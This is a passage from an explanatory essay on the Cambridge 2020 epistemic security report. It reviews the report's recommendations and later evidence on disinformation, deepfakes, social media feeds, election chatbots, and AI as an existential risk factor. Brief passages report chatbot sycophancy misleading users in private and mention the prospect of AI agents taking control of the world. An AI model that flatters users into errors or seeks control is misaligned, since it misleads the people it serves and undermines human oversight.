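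A related recommendation was to "signal boost" reliable information asymmetrically, meaning with methods that help true claims more than false ones. CSER's examples are scientific replication, journalistic fact-checking, the standards of evidence that courts use, and the quality checks that professional analysts apply to their own work. If a health ministry promotes only results that a second laboratory has repeated, for instance, it will usually promote sound findings and filter out flukes, but replication takes time, which is scarce in an emergency. Seger and colleagues added that communities disagree about what makes information reliable or useful, so whoever does the boosting has to work with those communities.

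Seger later described the common purpose of such measures as making it harder for adversaries to spread disinformation and easier for everyone else to find and recognise good information.

The fourth recommendation was to monitor information systems for changes, especially hostile action at times of tension. For example, a monitoring team might notice that hundreds of week-old accounts had posted the same sentence about a bank within an hour. CSER extends the task to forecasting how new platforms will affect collective action and tracking new claims that could undermine it in a crisis.

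The remaining three recommendations concern people who can do this kind of analysis. Governments should build the capacity to use systems mapping and red-teaming, which Seger and colleagues discuss at length in the final section, with examples from the workshops. Governments should also get to know experts who can advise them before and during crises. These experts work in different professions and may never have met. For example, a psychologist may understand why people choose one source over another, while a journalist knows how to check a claim quickly. The last recommendation is to fund research groups and training programmes, because the existing experts have other jobs and little time to spare.

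### Why the report rejects a "laundry list"

Seger and colleagues warned against treating epistemic threats as a "laundry list" with a narrow fix for each. They argued that societies have several connected weaknesses, so a solution to one can make another worse, which can in turn cause further problems.

In 2018 the sociologist Christopher Bail and his colleagues published an experiment in which they paid American Twitter users to follow an account that reposted messages from the other side of politics. The Republicans became more conservative. A platform that showed opposing views to all its users, hoping to make communities less insular, could therefore have increased the polarisation it wanted to reduce.

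Marks of trust can also backfire because they are worth stealing. In April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency, and announced explosions at the White House. American share prices fell by about 1% within minutes, then recovered when people learned that the story was false. The same message from an unknown account would probably have had no effect. A government that teaches its citizens to trust certified sources also needs to protect those sources from intruders.

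The argument is persuasive as a warning against haste, but "consider the whole system" doesn't tell an official how to spend a budget. Seger and colleagues did end up with their own list of seven items, three of which would pay for analysis that might reveal side effects before anyone commits to a fix. To that extent, the list is consistent with their argument. But a government can postpone research indefinitely, whereas it has to accept or reject a specific proposal with a price and a responsible minister. The warning also applies more strongly to some fixes than to others. Sending emergency advice by text message as well as on television could have unforeseen consequences, but a government doesn't need a long study before trying it.

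### What workshops can and can't find out

Expert workshops are good at finding plausible failures. A doctor knows how quickly wards fill up and a software engineer knows how quickly a rumour travels, but they may see the connection only when they draw both on the same map.

But a map of this kind doesn't show how likely or how large a failure would be. The participants could foresee that rumours would put some people off a vaccine, but not whether that would be one person in fifty or one in three, and a government would plan very differently for the two. The map also doesn't show whether an intervention, marked by a yellow box, would prevent thousands of deaths or none. The method can't settle whether epistemic security deserves money that could otherwise pay for hospital beds, either.

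The choice of participants also matters, because people who work on misinformation will tend to find it at the root of a crisis. If economists had mapped the same pandemic, they might have spent the day on sick pay, since a worker who can't afford to stay at home may ignore official advice even if he believes it. *What can we not know about the future*, a British Academy paper that takes COVID-19 and the break-up of Yugoslavia as its cases, describes a more general limitation, which is that forecasting practices are rooted in the order whose future they are supposed to predict. Participants with ties to the British state might, for instance, find it easier to imagine a hostile government spreading lies than their own health officials being wrong about masks.

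Seger takes a more favourable view. Writing in 2026, after using the method again in new workshops, she describes similar earlier work as predictive because it anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and events like the Southport riots. The Cambridge group deserves credit for thinking about a pandemic in 2018, but misinformation in an epidemic was not hard to predict by then. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, villagers in Guinea who feared that health workers were spreading the disease killed eight members of a visiting delegation. In October 2019, Johns Hopkins University ran a pandemic exercise, Event 201, that also covered misinformation. At least one of six broad scenarios will sooner or later resemble something in the news. A scenario should count as a successful forecast only if it was specific enough to turn out wrong, and a fair score would include the scenarios that have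 not come true. Dstl makes a more modest claim for this kind of work. The introduction to its short guide to thinking about the future, *Unfogging the Future*, says that planning gives a better idea of what is possible, but that some developments will go in completely unexpected ways.

Better estimates would require measurements, which remain scarce. The Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), a British research centre, explains in *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence* that there is no agreed framework for estimating the damage from foreign information operations, which makes it hard for officials to decide which incidents deserve a response.

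*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) proposes several metrics that could help. One is correction latency, the time a community takes to agree on whether something is authentic. Another is verification load, the resources and trouble needed to authenticate a claim, including the burden on honest people whom a checking system wrongly flags. If officials knew the correction latency for rumours after several violent crimes, they could test whether quicker police statements shortened it. Workshop participants had no way to test that intervention, though they could suggest it.

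Mathematical models can supply numbers, but only for imaginary societies. In *The synergy between two threats* (2022), simulated individuals must estimate a property of their surroundings to survive, and they can copy information from one another, some of it corrupt. On average, copying corrupt information multiplies an individual's chance of surviving a challenge by 1 − η/2, where η measures the harm from believing it and lies between 0 and 1. The chance is halved when η is 1 and falls by a tenth when η is 0.2. When others are likely to be honest and corrupt information is harmful, the best strategy is always to copy. The model measures epistemic security by how far a community relies on copying. This captures an important feature of a secure society, that people can safely depend on what others tell them. But nobody knows the value of η for Britain, so the model can't fill in the sizes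 missing from the workshop maps.

### Reception during the pandemic

COVID-19 gave the report an example that every reader understood. The WHO was already using the word "infodemic" for the flood of true and false information that accompanied the disease. In its summary of the report, CSER wrote that the contents were unlikely to come close to solving infodemics, but it hoped the recommendations would make democracies more resilient to similar events in future.

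Seger presented the idea to a general audience in February 2021, in a BBC Future article about how hard it is to act together when people can't agree on what is true. Its headline was "The greatest security threat of the post-truth age". The workshops could not support that ranking, because they had not compared epistemic threats with nuclear weapons or disease.

In her magazine article of December 2022, Seger argued that the fragmented response to COVID-19 pointed to a worrying trend. The response did show poor coordination, but one pandemic is not enough to establish a trend, and some of the fragmentation had little to do with misinformation. People who accepted the same facts about the virus still disagreed about how long to close schools, because they weighed children's education and the lives of old people differently.

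Researchers adopted the report's vocabulary more readily than its method. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites the report, and *Below the Surface* uses its definition. Both are scholarly works, but Seger and colleagues had wanted governments to act.

### Whether anyone adopted the recommendations

There is no clear case of a government adopting a recommendation because of the report. Several later measures resemble its recommendations, but each has another likely origin or no known connection to it.

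The closest match is a criminal offence in the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which makes it illegal to send a message that one knows to be false with the intention of causing non-trivial psychological or physical harm. This is much like the penalty for knowing falsehood that CSER had suggested. But the offence came from a proposal by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales and had been studying abusive communications for several years. It is also narrower than CSER's idea, because it requires an intention to harm and exempts recognised news publishers.

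In 2019, before the report, the British government set up a Counter Disinformation Unit, which it used during the pandemic to monitor false claims about the virus. In 2023 the campaign group Big Brother Watch revealed that government teams working on disinformation had also recorded criticism of pandemic policy by politicians and academics. A systems map might have shown this danger in advance by linking the monitors to people who merely disagreed with them.

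The call for multidisciplinary research groups may have led to the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), which the Turing launched in June 2022 to inform British security policy. *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022), from the technology trade association techUK, describes the centre's research as interdisciplinary but does not connect the centre with the 2020 report. The launch included an analysis of disinformation in Russia's war against Ukraine. CETaS covers security technology in general, so it at most partly meets the call for specialists in epistemic security.

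It remained unclear who in government was responsible for epistemic security. In February 2025 the British think tank Demos published *Epistemic security 2029*, which called on ministers to analyse the threats to the country's information supply and decide who should deal with them. A year later the fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) still found no single British institution responsible for keeping reliable information visible and trusted when it matters most.

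## How the report's four claims have stood up to evidence

The 2020 report's four themes (interference, scarce attention, insular communities and sources that are hard to evaluate) are also causal claims, which its workshops could not test. Researchers have since run experiments on tens of thousands of social media users, counted AI-made fakes in several elections, and tested how well people and chatbots recognise falsehoods. The claim about evaluating sources has held up best, while the claim about insular communities has the most evidence against it, at least if social media feeds are the supposed cause.

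### Adversaries and blunderers

A falsehood damages a collective decision only if someone produces it, enough people see it, some of them believe it, and the belief changes what they do. AI makes falsehoods cheaper to produce, which matters only if cost was holding propagandists back. *When transparency falls short*, a study of how platforms moderated content during an election, gives the usual account of how false stories reach people, in which recommendation software and ordinary sharing spread them quickly. It cites an analysis of Twitter by Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues (2018), which found that false news travelled faster and reached more people than true news.

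The 2024 elections were the first large test of what AI would add. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls that experts expected the US presidential race to be the "first AI election", with a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud. That flood didn't come, though there were some real attempts. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checking partners rated around that year's major elections. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, put the share at about 6% of the roughly 1,000 examples it had collected. CETaS, the Turing's security centre, identified 27 viral items across the British, French and European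 Parliament elections and found no sign that they had changed a result.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 political deepfakes from that period and judged that half were not made to deceive. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. These counts miss any fake that nobody noticed, and Meta has an interest in a low figure, but all of them show that AI was a small part of the problem in 2024.

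By the 2026 US midterms, AI-made political material was no longer rare. In early October, Franz and Ridout (2026) published *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. Ten days later, Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) gave a higher total, which may reflect a different way of counting as well as additional spending. It quoted the *New York Times*, which found that Republican campaigns and their allies had made more than 80% of the ads, often to show an opponent beside a polarising Democrat such as Hillary Clinton. Many ads do not disclose the use of AI, and Dale Leal (2026) notes in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that no federal rule covers it.

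So the biggest visible users of political AI in 2026 were domestic campaigns that bought their airtime openly. The $137 million is also small for American politics, a little over 1% of the roughly $10.8 billion in political advertising that the tracking firm AdImpact had projected for the whole election cycle. Spending doesn't measure the effect on votes, which Dale Leal, writing ten days before the election, described as yet to be seen.

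Foreign operations also continued. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian attempt to place almost 100 fake news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The operatives used ChatGPT to write the stories and invent seven reporters as their authors, and legitimate outlets published some of the material before OpenAI stopped the operation. Requests of this kind seem to be rare. In *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic reports that of 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude, about 0.5% concerned elections and about 0.002%, or roughly five conversations, broke its rules on election integrity. But a company sees only its own service, and a competent operation may need only one account.

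Publishing a story also doesn't ensure that people believe it. The best-studied case is the Russian accounts of 2016. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, published in 2023, Gregory Eady and colleagues combined a survey of American Twitter users with the posts that had appeared in their timelines. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures. Most of those users were already firm Republicans, and they saw far more posts from ordinary politicians and news outlets than from the Russians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between seeing the Russian posts and any change in attitudes or voting. Facebook's figure of 126 million people reached could include people who saw only one such post among thousands.

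Personal targeting was expected to make propaganda more effective. *Citizens Versus the Internet*, a 2020 review, reports that with 300 Facebook likes, software can predict someone's personality more accurately than their spouse can. Changing someone's mind is harder, though, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence on personalised messages mixed, with gains of about three percentage points in some studies and little or nothing in others.

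The evidence on blunderers is more worrying. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) estimated how 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines had affected Americans' willingness to be vaccinated. They tested a sample of the links in experiments and multiplied the effects by the number of Facebook users who saw each link. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced willingness more per view than unflagged links. But few people saw the flagged links, so unflagged links that encouraged doubt reduced willingness 46 times as much in total. Some of the most viewed unflagged links were accurate reports in mainstream newspapers of rare deaths after vaccination. The 2020 report was right to look beyond adversaries, although "blunderer" doesn't quite fit newspapers that reported accurately.

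### Scarce attention

If attention is scarce, publishers who need it should favour alarm, and important messages should get lost. The evidence for the first prediction is good. Upworthy, an American website, used to show random groups of readers different headlines for the same story and keep whichever drew the most clicks. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed about 105,000 of these headlines and found that each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by about 2.3%. Negative headlines can be true, however, so the study doesn't show that falsehood attracts readers.

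It is harder to tell whether feeds make people worse informed. The largest experiments were already running when the 2020 report came out. Meta let outside academics change the feeds of consenting users for three months around that year's US presidential election, and the first results appeared in 2023.

In one experiment, with about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual ranked feed with posts in date order. Participants spent much less time on the platforms and saw less abuse on Facebook, but they also saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge and attitudes did not detectably change, although some improvement would be expected if ranking software were the main problem. A second experiment removed posts that friends had reshared. Participants saw less untrustworthy material but also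 less of other political news, and they ended up knowing less about the news.

Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2024) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram altogether for the six weeks before the vote. Those who left Facebook seemed to know less about general news and perhaps to believe slightly less online misinformation. Feeds evidently mix useful and useless information, and it is hard to remove one without the other.

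None of these experiments tested the Cambridge group's main worry, whether an urgent message gets through in an emergency. An American who missed a campaign story in October 2020 could read it the next day, but that may be too late for a flood warning. A study of ordinary weeks will not show how often people miss such warnings.

### Insular communities

The claim about insular communities assumes a feedback loop. People join groups that share their views, software learns to show them similar content, and they become more certain and more hostile to outsiders, which makes the group more attractive to them.

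Evidence supports part of the loop. Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues (2023), also working with Meta, examined the political news available to 208 million American Facebook users and found that conservatives and liberals saw largely different stories. Most of the stories that fact-checkers had rated false circulated in a part of the platform with an almost entirely conservative audience, and there was no liberal equivalent.

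But seeing material from like-minded sources did not seem to polarise people. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) found that such sources supplied about half of what the median user saw on Facebook. They split some 23,000 users into two groups, one with the normal feed and one with about a third less of this material. After three months, the groups did not differ measurably on any of eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims.

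These results are strong evidence against the simple claim that the feed causes the hostility, but they have limits. As Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024, Meta had emergency measures in place around the election that reduced the spread of untrustworthy news, so the "normal" feed contained less of it than usual. The experiments also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, while their friends, newspapers and politicians carried on as before. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test, this is the more serious limit, because if polarisation is structural, changing one person's feed should do little even if changing everybody's would do a lot.

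Later work on X, formerly Twitter, has found effects by targeting hostile posts specifically. During the 2024 campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues gave 1,256 volunteers a browser extension that moved posts full of partisan animosity up or down their feeds. After ten days, the volunteers' feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, which the team compared to about three years of the national trend.

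In an experiment published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a ranked or a date-ordered feed for seven weeks. Those who moved to the ranked feed became more conservative on questions such as the war in Ukraine, though no more hostile to the other party. Moving users from the ranked feed to the date-ordered one did not reverse the shift, apparently because they kept following conservative activists they had found through the ranked feed. The Facebook experiments may have found so little for a similar reason, because the algorithm had already shaped whom people followed before it was switched off.

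A chatbot could in principle isolate users from one another by tailoring the facts it gives to each person. Fortune (2025) reported on an MIT team that put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily during the 2024 campaign and collected more than 16 million answers. The answers were sensitive to steering, but nobody has shown that this sensitivity makes users more insular.

### Judging sources

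The claim that sources have become harder to evaluate depends on people judging a message partly by who sent it and partly by whether it looks and sounds right. Looking and sounding right is now nearly useless as a sign that a message is real. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers, with about 86,000 participants, on whether people can tell synthetic media from real. Average accuracy was 55.5%, with a margin of error that included the 50% expected from guessing. Warnings don't fully solve the problem. In experiments published by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky in 2026, a faked video confession still influenced viewers' judgement of a person's guilt after the researchers had told them it was fake.

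Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even items they had made themselves.

People also increasingly let chatbots judge written sources for them. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. A search engine gives users ten links to choose from, but a chatbot usually gives one answer, so users inherit any mistake it makes in weighing the sources.

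Before the November 2026 midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools, which McQue (2026) covered for the US public radio network NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The researchers covered 63 close races and took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match what voters ask. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were out of date or wrong, and 5.9% contained errors that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

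Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes Claude giving registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, which is more harmful than giving deadlines that are too early. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Gardner reports that 32% of voting questions in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

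Other tests gave very different error rates. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported that nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported factual errors in nearly 36% of election answers. These figures cannot show a trend, because the first includes incomplete answers, a much lower bar than wrong ones. They also cannot be compared with the early 2024 test that PBS covered, in which four of five chatbots wrongly said that Nevada voters could not register in the weeks before an election.

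Chatbots are better judged against the sources people would use without them, and NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is a rare test that makes this comparison. With NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, NPR took 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the first page of a search engine. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the results below them.

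Chatbots seem to handle famous propaganda better than search does, but they still seem unreliable on local facts like registration deadlines. This may be because AI tools make more mistakes when reliable pages on a subject are scarce and dubious ones are common, as Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in work described by NPR. Professional fact-checkers look into a Russian lie about a monastery, whereas a county's polling rules may be on one badly kept web page.

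### The liar's dividend

Fakes also make real evidence easier to dismiss, an effect the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes* (2019). In August 2024, for instance, Donald Trump claimed that AI had generated a real photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how large the dividend could be. Suppose that 90% of real videos look genuine to a careful viewer, and that 60% of fakes do too. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Out of 1,000 videos:

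| Share of fakes | Real videos that look genuine | Fakes that look genuine | Chance that a genuine-looking video is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 855 of 950 | 30 of 50 | 855 ÷ 885 = 97% |
| 50 in 100 | 450 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 450 ÷ 750 = 60% |

The fakes are equally convincing in both rows, and the viewer is equally careful, but the doubt that a guilty politician can exploit grows from 3% to 40%. To bring trust back to 97% when half of all videos are fake, viewers would have to detect fakes so well that only about 3% of them looked genuine, instead of 60%. With the same share of fakes, people with the average accuracy that Diel and colleagues measured would be right to trust a genuine-looking video only about 55% of the time.

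The liar's dividend depends on the share of videos that people believe are fake, which may differ from the true share. If 5 in 100 videos are fake but viewers think 50 are, they will put the chance that a genuine-looking video is real at 60% when it should be 97%. Alarming people about deepfakes can therefore create the dividend by itself. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in experiments with about 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, where fact-checks and media literacy lessons reduced belief in false claims but also made people more sceptical of true ones. Knowing the source can justify more trust. A smaller share of clips is fake on a reputable evening news programme than among those posted by anonymous accounts the night before an election, so the programme's viewers can reasonably start from a row of the table with a lower share of fakes.

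Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether the liar's dividend exists in practice, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. They showed participants real political scandals, followed in some cases by the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support among people who had read about the scandal, but generally not among those who had watched a video of it. Most of the experiments predate cheap, realistic AI video. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) found an earlier stage of the same problem. When they showed about 2,000 British people a deepfake of Barack Obama, it left more of them uncertain than deceived, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less.

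### The sceptics' case

Ceren Budak and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* that the public debate wrongly assumes that the average person sees a lot of false and inflammatory content, that algorithms are largely responsible, and that social media is the main cause of problems such as polarisation. The research they review shows that exposure is low overall and concentrated in a fringe of people who look for the material.

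Nir Grinberg and colleagues (2019) found that 1% of the American Twitter users they studied accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources in 2016. Most people follow very little news of any kind, and Allen, Watts and colleagues (2020) estimated that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media consumption, including television.

Sacha Altay, Manon Berriche and Alberto Acerbi (2023) add that researchers often overstate the effects of exposure. People share things to joke, to complain or to show which side they are on, so a click or a share doesn't establish belief. Surveys overcount believers because some respondents guess or choose the answer that favours their party. Belief also doesn't always cause the behaviour that goes with it. For example, someone who already distrusts doctors may read anti-vaccine pages and refuse the vaccine, but would have refused it without reading them.

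If that is right, AI changes little, as Altay argued in 2023 with Felix Simon and Hugo Mercier. They argued that people who want false stories already have more than they can read, and that everyone else will ignore the new ones as they ignored the old. The 2024 elections were largely consistent with this argument, which deserves credit because many experts had publicly predicted the opposite.

### What averages miss

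The best reply to the sceptics is that their numbers are right but less reassuring than they seem, because small groups can do a great deal of damage. Only a tiny fraction of British people took part in the unrest after the Southport attack, and a national survey of beliefs might have missed them. Budak and colleagues largely agree, and want platforms to be held accountable for what happens at the extremes.

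Small average effects also matter when a society is near a threshold. About 95% of a community needs immunity to stop measles from spreading. If a rumour persuades 5 parents in 100 not to vaccinate, immunity in a town can drop from 97% to 92%, making an outbreak possible. Effects of this size are realistic in a crisis, when people have no settled opinion. In September 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, Sahil Loomba and colleagues showed people in Britain and the United States false claims about the vaccines. The share who would definitely accept one fell by about six percentage points in each country, compared with people who saw accurate information.

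An institution can fail even if nobody knows how many people a campaign persuaded. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election on suspicion of interference, after intelligence reports of coordinated promotion on TikTok. The judges had no estimate of how many votes this had changed.

The argument about slow loss of trust is weaker. An experiment lasting three months can't detect a decline that takes twenty years, but that shows only that such a decline is possible. Americans' trust in the mass media has fallen from about 70% in the 1970s to 28% in Gallup's 2025 poll, and much of the fall came before Facebook or ChatGPT existed. Fakes may be adding to it now, but nobody has found a good way to separate their effect from those of cable television, partisan politics and the media's own mistakes.

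### *AI Epistemic Risks* (2026)

Both sides of this dispute are mostly concerned with false content on social media. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) instead considers a world in which people think and learn with AI systems every day. The paper is partly a successor to the 2020 report, since Seger is one of its 30 authors. Rand and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio are also among them. It names three mechanisms of decline: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops.

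Persuasion and manipulation overlap most with the older work. Yang and colleagues include misuse for political or economic ends, which is what the adversaries described in 2020 did, now with better tools. They also include unintended harm, such as harm from sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. A sycophantic chatbot is a new kind of blunderer. The worried aunt could mislead only her relatives, but the chatbot may encourage millions of people in different errors, in private conversations where no one else can correct them.

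Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool, as people do with calculators. The 2020 report assumed that people were trying to evaluate information and finding it difficult, whereas the worry about offloading is that they stop trying and lose the skill. There is decent evidence that this can happen with schoolwork. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary school pupils access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, then 17% worse in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials that point the same way, and notes that earlier evidence came mostly from surveys and interviews. Judging a news story is a different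 skill from mathematics, and whether relying on AI weakens it still needs testing.

Feedback loops are the most distinctive addition. People learn from AI systems and companies train new systems on what people write, which may narrow the range of ideas in both. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wholly or partly wrote about 9% of recent US news articles, and evidence that chatbots are already affecting which words people use. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that writers who took ideas from AI produced better short stories that were also more like one another's. This is almost the reverse of the 2020 worry that insular communities would drift apart, because a feedback loop makes everyone's ideas more alike, including their mistakes. Yang and colleagues say that homogenisation is already happening and,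 with less confidence, that fragmentation may follow.

For the *Washington Post*, Schaul and Duncan had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides, using an address in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. Many errors came from websites that also seemed to have been written with AI, so one system was repeating another's mistakes. If voters repeat these errors online, later models may be trained on them too.

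Companies can filter some AI-written text out of their training data, but *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that filtering can't restore the independence of people whose habits AI has changed. How serious this is remains unknown. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) models the feedback loop between people and AI mathematically and finds that it can lead to improvement, a stable balance or decline, depending on how much people rely on AI. The model uses no data on actual people, so it can't show which of these is happening.

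Scarce attention is not one of the three mechanisms, but it appears in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) as an "epistemic flood", in which institutions can no longer process what the public sends them. The paper lists this threat alongside belief homogenisation and belief reinforcement. A planning office that used to get forty letters about a new road might get forty thousand, and have no way to find the forty from people who live there.

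Yang and colleagues also think that AI could be an unprecedented means of improving how people reason, but that it won't be by default. NPR's comparison with search engines gives some support to the idea that AI could help, and the voting answers give some support to the idea that it won't do so by default. They also argue that the mechanisms probably amplify one another. This is plausible, because a person who has stopped checking answers is easier to manipulate, and a manipulated person's posts become training data. But the evidence so far concerns each mechanism separately, so the claim that they compound is still a prediction.

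## The argument that epistemic decline is a catastrophic risk, 2020–2023

A society can get worse at knowing things without a catastrophe becoming more likely. Its citizens might come to believe more falsehoods about politicians and still cope well with a pandemic. Researchers on catastrophic risk therefore had to show that epistemic decline made a catastrophe more likely, and by enough to justify time they could have spent on pathogens or nuclear weapons.

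After the 2020 report, Seger still treated it as an open question whether epistemic threats create or worsen pathways to existential risk. CSER's *Elizabeth Seger*, a profile from her time as a researcher at GovAI, lists answering this question as one aim of her work. Several people tried to answer it between 2020 and 2023, most by tracing routes from bad information to disaster. Seger's own argument came last and doesn't require any epistemic decline.

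### Dafoe's four sentences

Dafoe wrote his September 2020 essay mainly for longtermists, who give great weight to how present decisions affect the distant future. Many of them had come to AI through what he called the superintelligence perspective. This perspective focuses on one or a few AI agents that have abilities far beyond any human's and might take control of the world. On this view, it makes sense to work with the few groups likely to build such a system, and what the public believes hardly matters.

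Dafoe added two other perspectives. In the AI ecology perspective, many different systems, some like agents and others more like services or companies, transform the world together without any one of them taking over. In the general-purpose technology perspective, AI resembles steam power or electricity, and even unremarkable systems can change how countries fight, govern and make money. He compared AI to the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change, though it is hard to blame any one person for these.

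The three perspectives are compatible, but the second and third make existing institutions much more important and draw attention to existential risk factors. Dafoe pointed out that someone who wants to prevent cancer may achieve more by reducing smoking than by investing in chemotherapy.

His case for epistemic security as one of these factors takes up four sentences. He wrote that social media had "arguably" made political communities more polarised and less attached to agreed facts, and that hostile states had tried to exploit this. Mass manipulation through psychological profiling, which the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had advertised, was not yet possible but might become so. If the advanced democracies became worse at deliberating, they would be less likely to shape advanced AI competently.

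The first two sentences now look weak as explanations of decline, since the Facebook experiments and the study of Russian accounts found little effect. But the last sentence doesn't depend on them, because bad deliberation would be a problem whatever its cause.

The last sentence does depend on public deliberation affecting what happens to AI, and an example elsewhere in the essay suggests that it may not have much effect. In 1946 a small group of American officials and scientists drew up the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which Dafoe considers the most serious plan for international control of nuclear weapons. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project to build the bomb, almost scuttled the plan, and the American envoy Bernard Baruch later distorted it and argued for it poorly. Groves had also encouraged decision-makers to believe that the American nuclear monopoly would last a long time,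 which he could do because he controlled the information about nuclear weapons and the world's supplies of nuclear material. The monopoly ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

This was a serious epistemic failure about a dangerous technology, so it supports Dafoe's general point. But it happened among a few officials working in secret, and a better-informed public could hardly have corrected it. If a few executives and officials make the important decisions about AI, the quality of their information may matter more than the quality of everyone else's. The public matters more for slower decisions, such as whether to pass a law, because a legislator has little reason to act on a danger that half her voters think is imaginary.

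### What a risk factor adds

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a severe crisis, and a society in good epistemic health would mishandle it 20% of the time. The chance of a mishandled crisis is then 10% × 20% = 2%. If epistemic decline raises the 20% to 40%, that chance doubles to 4%. The decline has added two percentage points of risk without making a crisis more likely.

These two points may not all be existential risk. If one mishandled crisis in ten would permanently destroy humanity's potential, the decline adds 0.2 points of existential risk. The problem is therefore ten times as large for someone who cares about all global catastrophes as for someone who counts only the permanent ones.

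The result also depends heavily on the size of the risk that the factor increases. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. If poor deliberation raised the AI risk by a tenth, from 10% to 11%, the extra percentage point would be ten times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. This explains why longtermists could take a four-sentence argument seriously. But a reader who puts the AI risk at 1 in 1,000 would get an increase of only 1 in 10,000 from the same calculation.

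All the numbers in the first example are invented, including the important one, the rise from 20% to 40%. Nobody had an estimate of that rise in 2020, and there is still no good one.

### The routes to disaster

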